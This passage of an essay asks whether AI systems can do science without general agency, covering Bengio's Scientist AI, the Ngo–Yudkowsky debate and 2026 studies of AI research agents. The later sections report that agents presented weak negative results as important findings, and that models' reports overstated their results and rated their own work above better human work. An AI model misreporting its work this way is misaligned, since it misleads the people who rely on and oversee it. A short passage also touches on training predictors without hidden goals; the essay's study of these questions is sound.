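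Luria's problem with bacteria shows how this works. He had two theories of their resistance to a virus, that it comes from earlier mutations or that the virus induces it. If the two were equally likely at the start, his uncertainty was one bit. Both predict a few survivors on a single plate, so counting them doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Suppose that separate cultures give very uneven counts 90% of the time if the mutation theory is right, but only 10% of the time if the virus induces resistance. Growing separate cultures then leaves an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. A machine could work out that this was the better experiment without wanting anything. People would carry it out and add the results to the data, and the cycle would begin again.

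The hard part for Luria was thinking of using separate cultures. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to generate experiments, favouring those with high expected information gain, but nobody knows whether it would have generated Luria's. Expected information gain also treats every bit as equally valuable, so counting the pebbles on a beach could score as highly as an experiment on bacteria. Under this proposal, people would still have to choose the problems and judge the importance of the results.

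In this design the system would also start afresh with every query. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent. Their research cycle also feeds new observations back, but through people who decide what to do between rounds. Together, the people and the machine pursue goals over a long period, and the agency comes from the people.

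Support for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to give such a predictor hidden goals. Separate code would handle any actions, such as searching, and LawZero is now studying agentic extensions. The proposal makes a good case that much scientific reasoning does not logically require goals, but it has not yet led to a discovery that would show how well such a system does science.

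### Models that stop learning

One reason Gwern gives in *LLM Daydreaming* to doubt that existing models can discover much is that they are frozen after training. Gwern compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major novelty. An old technique called dynamic evaluation could let a model keep learning as it reads, but ordinary systems don't use it.

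The other reason is that models, unlike people, don't think between questions. Gwern had the idea for the essay while working on an unrelated subject, the aesthetics of video games.

The comparison with amnesia is weaker than it sounds, because the condition is rare and probably few people who have it were working scientists. A model can also quickly reread a long record of its own work, and FunSearch used a database to carry good ideas from one request to the next. GPT-5.5, a commercially available frozen model, refuted the unit distance conjecture with a small hint, which counts against Gwern's suggestion that frozen models cannot move far beyond what is already known.

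Notes can miss some of what a researcher learns, however. Someone who has run fifty failed experiments may have a feel for the next one, and the laser builders Collins studied could not write down much of why they succeeded. If that is true of research generally, frozen weights would be a bigger handicap over a career than on a single problem. Thinking between questions is easier to imitate, since software can prompt a model day and night, as Gwern's daydreaming loop would. The difficulties are the cost of running it and telling the few good ideas from the rest.

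### Whether hard science needs goals

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether a machine could be much better than people at understanding the world but much less of an agent. Ngo expected that a system trained to prove theorems could far surpass people without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, and could imagine a "shallow" mind that proved a famous conjecture by memorising a huge number of simple proof patterns and searching very deeply. It would probably need an outer program to direct the search, because proving a theorem involves setting smaller goals along the way.

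Yudkowsky thought science was harder, partly because a scientific hypothesis is about the real world, so the system has to model that world. On many views of science, it also has to think up experiments, which means looking for actions whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. He called this planning. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider that others had built and run would need less of this ability.

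Bengio's calculation of expected gain also requires a machine to predict what would happen if somebody did an experiment, so he and Yudkowsky agree about much of what the task involves. They disagree about what training is likely to produce. Yudkowsky expected a system that can plan experiments to be very close to one that can plan other things, just as a system that drives red cars well can almost certainly drive blue ones. Bengio and his colleagues think a different kind of training can keep these abilities separate, but neither view has been decisively tested.

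Ngo proposed an intermediate case, an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing if it had to work for a month. He argued that long-term memory is a separate skill, which a system may lack if nobody trains it.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky contrasted two accounts of discovery. In the first, scientists have to be very goal-directed in finding and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from matching patterns and have little to do with real-world consequences. Yudkowsky said the first account was true and the second false, because flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in sensible places. Poincaré's insight on the omnibus supports this, since it followed a long period of deliberate work. But another person can sometimes show a scientist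 where to look by posing a good problem.

Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had an advantage in breadth, but said "the breadth doesn't add up" without depth. He could barely imagine a machine doing science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, and would have found it very surprising. Both men expected mathematics to need less depth than science.

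The mathematical results of 2026 fit that expectation, but they don't show whether the models' thinking was shallow. They are also a poor test of what a system can learn just by predicting text, because developers now also train models on problems whose solutions can be checked.

### Finding and discovering

Some philosophers think that a machine could produce a correct and important result without discovering anything. In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that discovery requires competence in the field and the ability to reflect on that competence, and that AI does not yet have enough of either. In her view, a Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace found the palace but did not discover it.

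Duede and Friedman answer with the example of the pulsar. Bell Burnell did not have the expertise to explain the signal, yet they think it would be absurd to deny that she discovered it. They somewhat understate her competence, since she had spent two years helping to build the telescope and knew what interference looked like on its charts, but she did not need a theory of pulsars to make the discovery. They conclude that to discover something is to reveal a gap in knowledge or bridge a known one, whatever abilities the discoverer has. By that standard, FunSearch discovered its packing rule.

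This dispute is mainly about who deserves credit for a discovery, which doesn't affect whether a new drug cures people. But the distinction between revealing and bridging gaps is useful, because both of Duede and Friedman's AI examples bridge a known gap rather than reveal a problem that people had missed. FunSearch improved on existing rules for a stated problem. The other example is an imagined future version of AlphaFold that predicts the structure of a protein no existing method can map.

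They also accept that competence and reflection are useful even if discovery can happen without them. A scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide where to put their time and money. If a machine produces findings but can't explain why they matter, someone else has to explain it.

### Problems that people supplied

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, counts solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. The model needed persistence and a sense of direction within each attempt, but it did not have to decide what was worth attempting, because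 people chose the problems.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a much longer effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the best-known problems in mathematics asks whether these equations can break down. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, that was 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. The agents could sustain that much work without general agency because they had a single problem, set by somebody else.

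It is less clear who chose the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people also told the agents which method to try, and choosing it may have been one of the hardest parts.

These are strong examples of what a system can do with a problem somebody else has stated. But a computer had checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and most research has no such check on whether a line of work is going well.

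### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers could not be checked automatically. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The two papers' authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

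The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both stopped with hours and more than half of the $3,000 left.

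Kirgis and colleagues had also told the agents to get reviews from other AI tools. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended accepting a paper, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The scaffold therefore supplied the criticism, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of rethinking the research.

The agents failed at persisting and at judging their own results, which a researcher has to do even on an assigned task. They did not lack goals, since people had chosen the questions, and they knew enough to start in a sensible direction. A human supervisor might have told them to start again, but the experiment did not test this.

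The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading machine-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Newer models have some of these weaknesses too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

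A clear measure of success may not be enough to solve a problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models could measure how well each attempt worked, but every measurement required an experiment, so trying many poor ideas was expensive. Their reports also overstated their results.

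Agents have done better in ordinary peer review. The Vector Institute reports that a paper by The AI Scientist passed review at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system's developers submitted three papers, of which this was one, and they consider such reviews a weak test. When a major AI conference had two committees separately review the same set of submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

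### One discovery and the whole of science

A system that answers questions can make a discovery if someone asks the right question and can recognise a good answer. For all of science to work this way, people would have to keep choosing questions and judging answers as fast as machines produced them. One mathematician spending a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem is true, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters and what to ask next.

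People could hand over those decisions too. One program might recommend problems, another run a laboratory and a third retrain the models on the results. No single program would have general agency, but the whole system would if it chose problems in many fields and pursued them for years, learning as it went. A machine doing all of science without people would have to be a system of this kind, because it would have to decide what to study. While people make those decisions, the machine can do a large share of the research without general agency, though it may overlook things nobody has asked it to look for, such as scruff on a chart.
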